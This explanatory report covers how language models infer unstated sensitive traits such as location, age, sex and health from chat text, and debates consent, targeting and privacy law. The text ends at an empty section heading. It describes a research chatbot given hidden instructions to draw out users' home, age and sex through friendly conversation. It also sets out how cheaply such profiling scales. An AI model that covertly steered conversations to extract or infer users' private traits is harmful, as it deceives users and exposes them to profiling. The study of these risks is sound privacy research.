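# Inferring unstated sensitive traits from chatbot conversations: accuracy, targeting and consent

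## What it means for a language model to infer an unstated attribute

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person from material in which they have not stated it. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can guess a writer's age, income, place of residence, health or politics from a handful of ordinary messages. Chatbot companies hold a great deal of such writing. If a model infers an illness that a user never mentioned, the user has had no chance to decide who should know about it.

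*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a paper from ETH Zurich, gives a well-known example. In a comment under an online post about commuting, the writer complains of always getting stuck at a nasty intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, inferred that the writer came from Melbourne. A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand lane, and central Melbourne uses it to keep turning cars from blocking trams. The researchers wrote the comment themselves, modelling it on real Reddit posts, so it illustrates how an inference works but is not evidence of how often one succeeds.

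### Disclosed, observed and inferred

Disclosed data are what the commuter states in their own words, namely that they commute and that an intersection annoys them. Observed data are what the website records without the commuter typing it, such as the time of posting, the device and the language setting. "Melbourne" is an inferred attribute, a trait that a system assigns, possibly wrongly, to a person who has not stated it.

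European regulators draw nearly the same distinctions. The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020) separate data that users actively provide, data that a service observes as they use it, and data that a company creates from the other two. An inferred attribute belongs to the third category because the company creates it instead of collecting it. (The board has since replaced this consultation draft with a final version.)

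Chat messages can belong to both of the first two kinds. The draft guidelines include content that a user has shared among their examples of observed data, because sharing is also activity on the platform. Similarly, a chat message discloses what it states, but it is also a sample of behaviour that shows how the person writes, about what, and at what time of day. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes the file that ChatGPT users can export, which contains the text of the messages, when they were created and which model answered. A series of timestamps might suggest the user's time zone even if the text did not.

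Some inferred attributes do little harm, so "sensitive attribute" here refers only to traits whose exposure or use can be particularly damaging, such as health, religion, politics, sexual orientation or income. The term is broader than "special category data" in European law, which includes health, religion and political opinions but not income, age or location.

### How a guess arises

Someone who wants to profile a person inserts that person's texts into a fixed prompt for inferring certain attributes. The model returns pairs such as "location: Melbourne", along with its reasoning if requested.

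A language model is trained to predict words across an enormous body of human writing, and this teaches it which words, subjects and circumstances tend to occur together. The Straits Times, in an April 2026 feature, gave the example of a term that appears in training text almost exclusively in connection with the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. A question containing that term makes the model more likely to guess Saskatchewan, whatever the question is about.

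Other cues work through circumstances. Staab and colleagues invented examples to show different levels of difficulty. In one, the word "kaypoh" and the particle "leh" place a writer in Singapore. In another, a one-zone transit ticket used near Stanley Park places the writer in Vancouver. A 23-year-old in Switzerland who mentions doing the "obligatory RS", or recruit school, before university is probably male, because Switzerland requires only men to do military service. Someone who watched the 1969 moon landing at the age of six was about 60 when the paper appeared. The researchers rated this example as harder when the writer recalls being in first grade instead of being six, because the reader must first convert the school year into an age.

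Most messages contain nothing so telling, so the guess rests on several cues together. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a short text that mentions traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), the price of karak (a spiced tea), and a memory of coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games. Roundabouts and malls weakly suggest the Gulf, and the Industrial Area, a well-known district of Doha, narrows the location to that city. The paper uses the school memory to estimate that the writer is around 28 to 33.

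Weak cues matter over a long conversation history because their effects multiply. Suppose one user in ten belongs to some group, so the odds for any given user are 1 to 9, and a certain cue appears 1.5 times as often among members as among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, each such cue multiplies the odds by 1.5. One cue raises the probability from 10% to about 14%, which is hardly worth acting on. Ten independent cues multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise the probability to 86.5%.

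This is an idealisation, because a language model does not carry out the sum explicitly and real cues are seldom independent. Somebody who asks about Linux, then servers, then a programming language has given much the same cue three times, and a system that counts all three will assign too high a probability to its inference. Some traits also take more text to infer than others. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, fed a model growing portions of users' ChatGPT histories and found that it typically settled on the right country very early but took much longer to settle on the right age bracket.

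### Telling cues and stereotypes

The mention of a hook turn is almost enough to show that the commuter lives in Melbourne, because few people elsewhere have reason to complain about waiting for one in a car. It isn't conclusive, since cyclists make hook turns in several countries and a commuter can move away. The inference also depends on the surrounding words. The Straits Times built its feature around an invented traveller called Marcus, who is visiting Melbourne and asks a chatbot what a hook turn is after almost causing an accident. His question also points to Melbourne, but it suggests that he is visiting, because a driver who lived there would hardly need to ask.

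Stereotypes are a different kind of cue. When Zaman and Garimella read 600 of their model's explanations for its guesses, they found that questions about Linux, software engineering or finance regularly led it to answer "male". This association holds to some degree in many populations, so relying on it can raise a model's average score. But it carries no information specific to the writer, and the resulting errors all affect women who write about these subjects. The association may also come from the wrong population, as when a model trained mostly on Western text applies Western associations to a user in Lagos or Karachi.

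The method is open to doubt because the explanation a model writes may not match the computation that produced its answer. In this case, the errors leaned the way one would expect from the explanations, which makes this interpretation more credible.

Researchers can instruct a model not to guess from stereotypes, as *GraphProfiler* (2026) does. Its prompt allows indirect clues only if they are "concrete and attributable to the user". The model can infer age from school timelines, children's ages or retirement, but it can infer sex only from an explicit or concrete gendered self-reference. If the texts don't support an inference, it must answer "Unknown". The model might not follow these instructions, and a company that wants a label for every user has little reason to include them.

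### What came before

Predicting private attributes from digital records predates chatbots, and *Beyond PII* (2025) describes it as a long-standing area of language research. Its usual form was author profiling, in which researchers collected texts by writers whose traits they knew and used them to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. Labelled data were scarce, and the main source in English was PAN, a yearly competition that ran profiling tasks from 2013 to 2018. The tasks mostly used tweets and each covered one to three traits, commonly gender and age.

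In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that they could predict traits such as sexual orientation and political affiliation without any writing, using the pages people had "liked" on Facebook. They too needed a large group of volunteers whose traits they already knew, and they fitted a statistical model for each trait.

A general language model doesn't need labelled training data for each trait. With the same prompt, it can guess eight traits or a ninth that nobody has labelled. Two comparisons by Staab and colleagues suggest that little accuracy is lost by skipping task-specific training. On 1,900 English tweet samples from the 2018 PAN competition, GPT-4 named the author's gender correctly about 90% of the time, while the best specialised entry had reached 82%. The researchers had no access to the official test set and used part of the published training data instead,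 so the figures are not strictly comparable. The second comparison used New York census records, which contained facts such as district, occupation and citizenship but no prose. GPT-4 guessed income, gender or place of birth from these facts almost as accurately as a classifier trained on about 100,000 records. Inference therefore relies partly on statistical knowledge of which circumstances tend to occur together.

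### Knowing whether a guess is right

A model can guess an attribute without labelled examples, but researchers need them to measure how accurate its guesses are. These labels, called the ground truth, can come from human readers or from the users themselves. Staab and colleagues read Reddit profiles and recorded what they could conclude, while Zaman and Garimella asked the users. Human readers can label only people whose writing reveals the attribute, so scoring against their labels measures how closely the model agrees with a careful reader. A survey also covers people whose writing contains no visible clues, so it is a harder test and closer to the situation of a company guessing about all its users.

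Studies of this kind of inference often report precision and recall. Suppose ten of 100 users have diabetes, and a model labels eight users "diabetic", six of them correctly. Precision is the share of labelled people who fit the label, which is six out of eight, or 75%. Recall is the share of people who fit the label that the model finds, which is six out of ten, or 60%. The model has wrongly labelled two users and missed four who have diabetes. The overall share of correct answers is 94%, but that figure doesn't reveal either kind of error, and a model that labelled nobody would still score 90%.

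### Why chat text differs from posts and searches

Chat histories are much longer than the Reddit profiles in the ETH study, most of which held fewer than 4,000 characters. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 ChatGPT conversations that 1,252 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated for research, an average of about 160 each. People willing to donate a full history may not be typical, but the difference in length is too large for that to explain.

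They are also candid, because people give context to get better help, whereas a post addresses an audience and a search query is usually a few words. Zaman and Garimella used a model to sort the messages and found personal information in about a third of them. Users seldom stated their age or gender and far more often mentioned work, studies or habits while asking for something else. *Beyond PII* adds that the human-like manner of chatbots makes people more likely to reveal more than they intend. A chatbot can also ask questions. Staab and colleagues simulated one with hidden instructions to steer friendly conversation towards the user's home, age and sex.

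Chats reveal some traits better than older records do, but not all. For 212 Indian users who also donated their Google and YouTube histories, Zaman and Garimella found that chats were the best source for guessing age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income. The group was small and mostly male, so the ranking is tentative.

The other difference is who holds the text. Anyone can copy a public post, and the adversary in the ETH study is a stranger who does so. A single company stores a chat history under one account, alongside the observed data, and the user has accepted that company's terms. Researchers, courts and advertisers may later obtain some of the history.

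### Targeting and consent

Targeting means choosing who receives a commercial, political or other message, or which message a person receives, based on what the sender knows or believes about them. The sender can often use a proxy, an innocuous signal that correlates with a sensitive attribute, instead of the attribute itself. For example, an advertiser who selects people interested in low-sugar recipes will reach many diabetics without having access to anyone's diagnosis.

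Consent is permission from a person who understands what they are permitting and is free to refuse. This is straightforward for disclosed data, because the person knows what they wrote. The commuter at the intersection knowingly shared a complaint about traffic and may have agreed to let a company process it, but did not know that it revealed their city.

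## Three views on whether consent can cover inferred traits

Privacy scholars disagree about how to respond when a system infers someone's city from a complaint about traffic, or an illness from a run of recipe questions. Some want the law to protect people against certain inferences, whatever they agreed to when they typed. Others would allow the inferences and regulate what companies do with them. A third group thinks consent could still work if companies asked about the inference itself, showed it to the person and accepted a refusal.

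Most of these arguments predate chatbots. They address credit scores, shopping records and online advertising, so some need adjusting before they apply to conversations with a language model.

### Protecting people against the inference itself

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that European data protection law gives people some control over how companies collect and process their data, but very little over how companies evaluate it. It calls inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct or delete them than they have over data they supplied. Wachter and Mittelstadt agree that companies should ask before collecting sensitive data. But they think the main problem is what a company can infer from the data and what it then decides, and permission to collect the data doesn't settle either.

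Their proposed right covers only "high-risk" inferences. An inference qualifies if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, or is likely to. It also qualifies if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and a company relies on it for an important decision such as a loan. The two researchers leave open whether lawmakers should require both conditions instead. A chatbot company's guess that a user is pregnant would qualify as an invasion of privacy even if no lender saw it, but a guess that she prefers short answers probably would not qualify.

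Before drawing high-risk inferences at scale, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. For example, a company that wants to infer depression from late-night messages in order to choose advertisements would have to justify using private messages to infer a health condition, justify doing so for advertising, and show how often the inference is wrong. Statistics can settle only the last point. The other two require a judgement about what is acceptable, which Wachter and Mittelstadt do not want companies to make alone. The words "at scale" leave room for trials, since a company cannot show that a method is reliable without first trying it.

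Wachter and Mittelstadt would also have the company tell people, at a minimum, what it intends to infer, how far it relies on proxies for sensitive attributes, and whether any of the links are counterintuitive, as when a lender judges creditworthiness from clicking behaviour. They cite as a precedent a German law from 2010, no longer in force, that required companies to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data when scoring credit. It also forbade predictions based solely on a person's address. A company that used the address at all had to tell the person and keep a record of the notice.

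Afterwards, a person could contest both the inference and any decision that followed from it. How much this achieves depends on the kind of inference. If a company wrongly believes that "Jessie is a homeowner", Jessie can produce evidence, and the company has its own reasons to want accurate data. If it predicts that "Jade will default on a loan in the next five years", nobody can show today that the prediction is false. Jade can object that the data are irrelevant or incomplete, or that the method is unreliable, and she can offer further information, but the company may still keep its prediction. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept this because they want to open a dialogue while leaving the decision to the company. Many inferences from chats are like Jessie's, since users know their own age, religion and home town.

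The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff proposes a stricter standard in *Predictive privacy* (2021). He argues that a system violates a person's predictive privacy when it uses data about many other people to predict sensitive information about that person, against their will or without their knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. The prediction need not be correct, so a system that wrongly treats a woman as pregnant also violates her predictive privacy. This is true even if no one learns of the prediction, as long as an automated system treats her differently because of it.

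Mühlhoff argues that someone who agrees to the collection of their messages has not agreed to the collection of a sensitive attribute that a model predicts from those messages. A company can obscure this difference by renaming "likelihood to develop cancer" as "insurance risk coefficient", which sounds like an internal business number even though the two may be the same.

He also objects to the step from a probability to a decision, which he calls crossing the "prediction gap". A model trained on data from many people can at best give a probability, such as a 70% chance that a given user is diabetic. Treating that user as diabetic means betting on one outcome and ignoring the rest. Mühlhoff considers it generally wrong to treat people on the basis of such bets, even when the odds are good, whereas Wachter and Mittelstadt would permit it if the company could justify the inference. Mühlhoff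 accepts, however, that society must weigh his principle against beneficial uses of prediction in fields such as medicine.

### How some people's disclosures expose others

Both proposals rest on an older argument against relying on consent, which Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) made in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. Consent treats privacy as an individual choice, but a company can use what a few people disclose about themselves to learn how to recognise the same trait in everyone else. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the choice of the few who consent binds the rest.

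Their example is the American retailer Target. Some customers told the company they were pregnant by signing up for a baby shower registry. Analysts compared these women's purchases with those of other customers, found the habits that set them apart, and searched for those habits in the records of shoppers who had never mentioned a pregnancy. The women on the registry must have been a tiny proportion of all customers.

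Suppose, for example, that a company's chatbot has 10,000 users, and 500 of them agree to tell the company whether they have diabetes. The company then checks which of these volunteers have ever asked the chatbot about carbohydrates in food.

| Volunteers (invented figures) | Asked about carbohydrates | Never asked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Do not have diabetes | 45 | 405 | 450 |
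| Total | 75 | 425 | 500 |

One volunteer in ten has diabetes. Among those who asked about carbohydrates the share is 30 out of 75, or 40%, and among those who never asked it is 20 out of 425, or about 5%. The company can now use these rates to estimate the chance of diabetes for each of the 9,500 users who refused to answer questions about their health. If they resemble the volunteers, 1,425 of them have asked about carbohydrates, and about 570 of those have diabetes.

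Suppose that one of the 30 volunteers in the top left cell withdraws her answer. The company recalculates from the remaining 74 volunteers who asked about carbohydrates, 29 of whom have diabetes. Her chats still contain the question, so the company's estimate of the chance that she has diabetes falls from 40% to 39%. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that the closer the people who consent come to a representative sample, the less difference any one person's refusal makes.

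A user could protect herself better by never asking about carbohydrates, which would lower the estimate to 5%. But she would have to know that the question affects the estimate, and she would not get an answer to it.

The argument holds only to the extent that the volunteers resemble everyone else. If people with diabetes who refuse to answer also tend to avoid the subject, and only 30% of them have asked about carbohydrates instead of 60%, then 285 of the 1,140 refusers who asked, or 25%, have the illness. The company would still assume 40%, because it can learn only from the volunteers. The refusers then escape some exposure, but a larger share of the labels the company gives them are wrong.

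Language models strengthen the argument in one respect. They have already learned many such associations from public writing, so a company may not need any of its own users to volunteer information. The consenting minority then consists of strangers who wrote about their illnesses on forums years ago, and no chatbot setting can withdraw what they wrote.

Mühlhoff concludes that privacy is a collective matter. He argues that users have a duty to ensure that the data they share do not enable harmful treatment of other people. It is hard to see how an individual could fulfil that duty, and later work shifts the responsibility to institutions. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Predictive analytics and the GDPR*, describe the "prediction power" of certain actors as a risk to society and propose that the law should protect predictive privacy on the basis of collective interests.

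The best reply to these arguments is that the line is hard to draw. The legal scholar Paul Ohm observes that it is difficult to prevent harmful inference while permitting scientific inference. Mühlhoff's own example of useful general knowledge, that smoking correlates with cancer, comes from the same kind of statistical work as a prediction about one smoker. Wachter and Mittelstadt also list obstacles to their proposal, including trade secrets, intellectual property and the freedom to conduct a business. They reject the simplest solution, letting people stop companies from building models out of their data, because it would sacrifice too much public and commercial value.

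A duty to justify inferences is harder to apply to chatbots than to credit scoring. A credit scorer draws one kind of inference and can prepare to defend it, whereas the developer of a general language model cannot justify in advance every trait the model might guess from a message. The duty could realistically cover only the inferences that a company deliberately produces, keeps or acts on. It would still have some value, but it would apply more to how inferences are used and less to the inferences themselves.

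### Regulating uses and harms

Many privacy laws, like Europe's, give extra protection to a list of sensitive categories of data. In *Data Is What Data Does*, the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2024) agrees that some situations call for more protection than others, but he calls the list a dead end. He argues that the categories follow no coherent theory and that many have boundaries too blurred to use. A company can also get around them by using other data as a proxy.

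Solove's main argument is that nearly all personal data are arguably sensitive. Many laws also treat data as sensitive if someone could infer a sensitive fact from them, and machine learning can draw such inferences from most ordinary data. The special categories therefore "can swallow up everything". He concludes that most organisations are already processing vast amounts of data in breach of these laws.

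A chatbot user might ask where to buy halal meat for a dinner party. If a law protected the statement "I am Muslim" but not this question, a company could learn much the same from the question without restriction. A broader law that protected the question would, for consistency, also have to protect questions about opening hours during Ramadan, and perhaps a regular gap in someone's messages at Friday lunchtime. The company would soon need special permission to handle ordinary conversation, and the extra protection would no longer distinguish sensitive data from other data. A lawmaker could instead protect the question only when the company draws a conclusion about religion from it, but then the protection would depend on what the company does with the words, which is Solove's point.

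He would therefore make protection proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring data. The question about halal meat would need little protection if the chatbot used it only to name a butcher. It would need more if the company stored a label for the user's religion, and much more if that label could reach a government that persecutes Muslims.

Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, also doubts that individual control can protect privacy, but for a different reason. Machine learning can extract insights from data that look innocuous or irrelevant, so a person cannot anticipate which data need protecting. Clearer privacy notices would not solve this, because the person would still have to predict what a model will find. She calls the result an "inference economy" and argues that protections based on individual control no longer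 work in it.

Her remedy differs from Solove's. Privacy law usually focuses on the relationship between a person and whoever collects their data, whereas Solow-Niederman describes a triangle of people, collectors and the processors who draw inferences from the data. Collectors and processors depend on one another, and regulators could intervene in the relationship between them. For instance, a tutoring app may collect a pupil's messages and send them to another company's language model. The pupil deals only with the app, but either company could draw the inferences. A rule about what one company may pass to the other would protect the pupil without requiring the pupil to do anything. Where a single company runs the chatbot and owns the model, regulators could not intervene at this point, but they could do something similar when the company deals with advertisers or shares its logs.

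Other legal scholars share the dissatisfaction with control. In *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference*, Zeide (2024) endorses Ignacio Cofone's argument in *The Privacy Fallacy* that the law misses the true nature of privacy harm by concentrating on individual control and procedural compliance. Aggarwal (2024), a law professor at the University of Miami, is more concerned that rules against inferences as such could squander their future benefits. Aggarwal suggests targeting harmful uses instead as one possible approach, which may suit some sectors better than others.

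The argument from benefits is stronger for chatbots, because a language model can hardly answer well without inferring something about the person asking. Its answer depends on the whole conversation so far, and much of that carries hints about the speaker. If someone asks how much paracetamol "she" can have at 11 kilos, a safe answer depends on recognising that the patient is a small child. If someone asks what they can claim for a home office before the 31 January deadline, they probably need British tax rules. A system that avoided all such inferences would have to keep asking questions or give generic answers. The same computation makes these inferences and produces the answer, so a regulator could not switch off the inferences as a separate step.

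The commercial version of this argument predates chatbots. *The Problem with Paul Ohm's Suggestion to Regulate Inferences to Protect Privacy*, a 2011 blog post, used examples from the blogger's life to oppose Ohm's proposal. A butcher who had seen years of his purchases recommended an excellent cut of steak. His mobile phone company reviewed his usage and called to offer a more sensible plan. Both inferences served the customer, and asking permission first would have seemed odd.

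These examples justify only inferences that serve the person in the exchange. They do not show that a chatbot company needs to keep the label "parent of a small child" after it has answered the question about paracetamol, or to let an advertiser select by it. The butcher's inference also concerned meat, and the customer learned of it as soon as the butcher made his suggestion. A butcher who noticed a switch to lean cuts, concluded that the customer had heart trouble and told an insurer would also be drawing on the customer's purchases, but few people would call that good service. Defenders of harm-based rules can accept all this, since they would judge the two butchers by what each did with the inference.

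They have more trouble with harms that nobody notices. A user who sees an ad for a high-interest loan cannot tell whether the company inferred that she was short of money or showed everyone the same ad. She has no reason to complain, and a regulator who waits for complaints will find little to act on. Companies can also describe what they do in harmless terms. Mühlhoff expects them to exploit this, so he wants outside auditors as well as rules. Wachter and Mittelstadt would add that people lose control over how others see them before any provable damage occurs.

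Solove would answer that his approach covers risk as well as harm, so a regulator could act early. Somebody would then have to assess the risk before the company went ahead, and that assessment would be much like the justification Wachter and Mittelstadt propose. The two camps are closer than they first appear. Wachter and Mittelstadt already weigh the damage from an inference against its benefit, and Mühlhoff's definition requires a decision with consequences, which leaves open whether a prediction that nobody acts on wrongs anyone. They still disagree over whether a sensitive label unused in a file is already a problem, and whether a company must justify itself before anyone has shown a danger.

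### Asking separately and showing the result

Nobody asked the commuter at the intersection for permission to infer their city, and the obvious remedy is to ask. Under the fullest version of this proposal, a company would name the kind of trait it wants to infer, request permission separately from its general terms, show the person what it concluded, and let them refuse or correct the result without losing the service. Different parts of this proposal have different supporters.

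In *Tell me something new* (2024), Bart Custers of Leiden University and Helena Vrabec, who worked both at Leiden and at the grocery delivery company Instacart, make a case for showing people what companies infer about them. People who exercise their data rights often get back what they already know, such as their address and date of birth. A company's conclusions about them would be new to them and may affect them more. For example, the statistic "55% of all teenagers are gamers" is not personal data, but it becomes personal data when a company applies it to John, a teenager, and records a 55% probability that he is a gamer. Broader rights of access would let John see that inference. Custers and Vrabec think broader rights may fit the aims of European law better than a narrow reading, though they seek a balance and discuss the drawbacks at length.

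According to Wachter and Mittelstadt, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, held that people can correct even a prediction by supplying information that would change the assessment. They say the EU's Court of Justice has taken a narrower view on opinions and assessments. The GDPR supports the freedom to refuse, since on their reading consent is not free if people must give a service more data than it needs before they can use it. The campaign group noyb filed complaints of "forced consent" against Google, Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook on 25 May 2018, the day the regulation took effect.

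Mühlhoff partly shares this view. He wants companies to name any sensitive attribute they infer and to show people the prediction as a range of probabilities before anyone acts on it, so that they can challenge it. A user who saw "diabetes: 40%" would learn both what the company suspects and how weak the suspicion is.

Custers and Vrabec report that businesses seem to favour narrow readings of the right of access, under which people can obtain only the data that a company collected from or about them. In March 2023 the American industry association TechNet argued against a broad right of access in Oregon's privacy law. Companies regard profiles as part of their competitive edge and may claim that outsiders could use them to reverse-engineer their methods. This objection is stronger against revealing how a model works than against revealing what it inferred about a user. It would be difficult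 to reconstruct a model from one user's "diabetic" label, although many users who pooled their labels could learn more.

Separate consent would give people like the commuter the knowledge they lacked, and it partly answers Barocas and Nissenbaum's objection. In the invented example, refusing to take part in the diabetes survey protected nobody, because the volunteers' answers revealed the rule. But if a company may not estimate a user's health without her permission, and it obeys, her refusal protects her however many volunteers' answers it used to learn the rule. The tyranny of the minority, which defeats consent to disclosure, therefore does much less damage to consent to being labelled. Barocas and Nissenbaum say that consent has a role, but they object to relying on it alone to protect privacy.

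Separate consent also lets people make different choices. One person with diabetes may be glad if a chatbot adapts every recipe without being told about the condition, while another wants no company to know. Neither a ban on health inferences nor a regulator's ruling that they are harmless would respect both preferences. A chatbot could also ask for consent during a conversation about food, when the question is relevant, which a privacy policy cannot do.

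With this design, however, a company that asks "may we use our guess that you are pregnant?" has already made the guess. It could ask earlier and more generally, for example whether it may infer anything about the user's health, but the user would then be agreeing without knowing what it might infer. A company could also do both, asking about the category first and then showing the user each result before using it. This would come closer to real consent but would interrupt the user more often.

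Showing users the result can also harm them. Mühlhoff gives the case of a model that predicts a severe and incurable genetic disease from easily available data. People with the disease may not know they have it and may never want to know. If a predicted pregnancy appears on a shared family computer, the people the user lives with can see it. Correcting a result also carries a risk, though a smaller one. A user who replaces the wrong religion with the right one discloses her religion, and even answering "no" rules out one possibility.

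Separate consent would also require people to answer a large number of questions. Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a "transparency paradox" in which a notice simple enough to read leaves out the details that matter, while one that contains them would confuse even sophisticated users. Separate consent does not remove this problem. A company that inferred 30 traits about each user and revised them monthly would have 360 results a year to show each user. It could group them under headings such as "health" and "money", but people would again be agreeing to something vague.

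The most serious objection is that a company may never label users with a sensitive trait. It could show an advertisement for glucose monitors to everyone who has asked about carbohydrates. In the invented example, 40% of that audience has diabetes, four times the share among all users, but no file contains the word "diabetes". Mühlhoff notes the same gap when a model goes straight from someone's data to a yes-or-no decision and the sensitive information stays implicit. A right to see inferences would show users nothing in either case. The proposal would also have to cover revealing proxies, which is why Wachter and Mittelstadt consider it crucial that companies tell people when they use known proxies for sensitive attributes.

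In medicine, consent comes after other checks. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that before a patient signs a consent form, clinicians have already had to persuade their peers and a review board that the expected benefit justifies the risk. There are limits to what anyone may ask of the patient. Online, a click has often been the only check, and it makes almost any practice permissible. Separate consent to inferred traits would be more credible if someone first ruled out the requests that no company should make. Its supporters would then need a standard of reasonableness or harm, which they would have to borrow from one of the other views.

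### The questions on which the views part

Evidence cannot settle the parts of this disagreement that are about values, such as whether a company wrongs someone by holding a correct guess about them that it never uses. Much of the rest depends on questions that researchers can investigate.

One question is how much models can infer. Solove's argument depends on ordinary data usually leading to sensitive inferences, but a model that can guess someone's country may not be able to guess their illness. Accuracy also affects which remedy matters, because people need a way to refuse inferences that are usually right and a way to correct those that are often wrong.

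Another question is whether withholding information protects users. If models could not easily infer what careful users left out, ordinary consent to disclosure would keep much of its value, and Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument would be weaker for chatbots. The early evidence is mixed. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users explicitly described themselves and found that a model could still infer traits from the rest, but it was wrong about many of those users.

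How much each proposal would change depends on what chatbot companies do with their inferences. If a company discards a guess once the chatbot has replied, there is little to justify or display, and the case for leaving the practice alone is strong. If the company keeps the guess in a profile or sells access to people who share the trait, the comparison with the helpful butcher no longer holds. The harm-based view also depends partly on whether inferred traits make targeting more effective. Advertisers might do just as well by responding to what someone says in the current conversation. A stored profile would then add little persuasive power, though it could still expose someone or help a company discriminate.

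Both critics and defenders of consent make assumptions about what people foresee. Solow-Niederman holds that nobody can anticipate which data will turn out to be revealing. If users expect many of the inferences companies draw, the permission they already give covers more than she thinks. If they do not, it matters how they react when they see the inferences, and whether they make real choices or approve everything to get back to their conversation.

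Existing law affects all three positions. Where it treats an inferred trait like data the person supplied, Wachter and Mittelstadt already have part of what they ask for, and the problem Solove warns about, categories that expand to cover everything, already exists. Where it doesn't, companies may be free to infer traits without the permission they would need to ask about them.

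## Tests on public posts, and whether removing personal details prevents inference

Much of the evidence on how much models can infer, and on whether removing personal details prevents it, comes from public posts, which researchers can collect far more easily than private chats. Researchers still usually compare their results with the October 2023 ETH study, the source of the hook-turn example, although the models it tested are now several generations old.

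### The ETH study

Staab and colleagues randomly sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They used only comments from 381 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. They read the profiles and labelled each with what they could infer about eight attributes, rating each label from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. They could see which subreddit a comment came from and could use a search engine in the hardest cases. The work took about 112 hours and produced 1,184 labels. They kept the 1,066 that they had rated at least 3 for certainty, or "quite certain".

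Nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, then received each writer's comments without the forum names and gave three ranked guesses per attribute. GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that matched the researchers' label in 85.5% of cases (top-1 accuracy). One of its three guesses matched in 95.2%. A guess at an exact age counted as correct if it fell within five years of the label.

| Attribute | Labels scored | GPT-4's top-1 accuracy |
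|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Sex makes up more than a quarter of the labels and has only two possible answers. GPT-4's accuracy over the other seven attributes is about 81%. GPT-4 scored lowest on income, partly because it tended to answer "low income" where the researchers had recorded no income. Its accuracy on income rises to 87% if its second guess also counts.

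GPT-4 took 5 to 20 seconds to analyze a profile that took a human reader a few minutes. The researchers estimate that using the model for the whole job was 240 times faster and cost a hundredth as much. They compared one person reading every profile with one person running a script on many profiles at once, which fairly reflects how someone would use the method. A patient stranger could always have profiled a Reddit user, but the model makes it cheap to profile thousands.

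GPT-4 might have seen these old comments during training and memorized them. To check, the researchers gave several of the models the openings of 720 longer comments and compared the continuations with the originals. The close matches were things like well-known jokes, web addresses and a paragraph of law, so the models were probably not relying on memorized profiles.

### Agreement with careful readers

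The study's main limit is that its ground truth came from readers, not from the Reddit users themselves, and covers only cases where those readers felt fairly sure. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, and the researchers were confident about roughly a quarter of them. They could label income for only 40 people. GPT-4 agreed with them on 25 of the 40, and the study gives no result for the other 480. A company that guessed every user's income would have to include people like those 480. If GPT-4 were right about 30% of them, or 144 people, its accuracy over the whole group would be 169 out of 520, or about 33%, compared with the 62.5% in the table.

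Some labels may also be wrong. A second reader checked about a quarter of the data. Where both readers were fairly certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and only seven of the differences were serious. GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of the labels on which both readers agreed, so some of its apparent mistakes may have come from doubtful labels. But agreed labels can still be wrong, because the readers and the model could all mistake a woman who writes about engines for a man.

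The eight attributes also leave out health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Solove claims that ordinary data usually reveal something sensitive. The results support this for income, but only by analogy for the four omitted traits.

### The simulated chatbot

The 85% figure comes entirely from Reddit comments, though people sometimes quote it as if it described chatbot conversations. The same paper includes a chatbot test, but it involved no human users because the researchers thought it would be unethical to extract private facts from real people.

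The researchers used GPT-4 to play both the chatbot and the user. The chatbot had hidden instructions to draw out the user's location, age and sex, while the user had an invented profile and instructions not to reveal any of these facts. Over 224 conversations with 20 such users, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time overall, with accuracy of 67.9% for sex, 60.3% for location and 49.6% for age.

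These figures are much lower than the Reddit results, though the researchers describe them as similar. For sex, random guessing would be right about half the time. The test may understate what a chatbot could learn from someone who is off guard, because the simulated users were deliberately guarded and the researchers modelled their answers on the hardest Reddit examples. It may also overstate what a chatbot could learn, because a real person can grow suspicious or leave. The test shows that a company could build such a chatbot with 2023 technology, but its percentages are weak evidence about real users.

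Later studies have come closer to real use. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that, among the attributes its model inferred, the first guess was correct 76.5% of the time and at least one of three guesses was correct 94.3% of the time. Zaman and Garimella came closer still, using real ChatGPT histories and the users' own answers.

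### Later datasets and newer models

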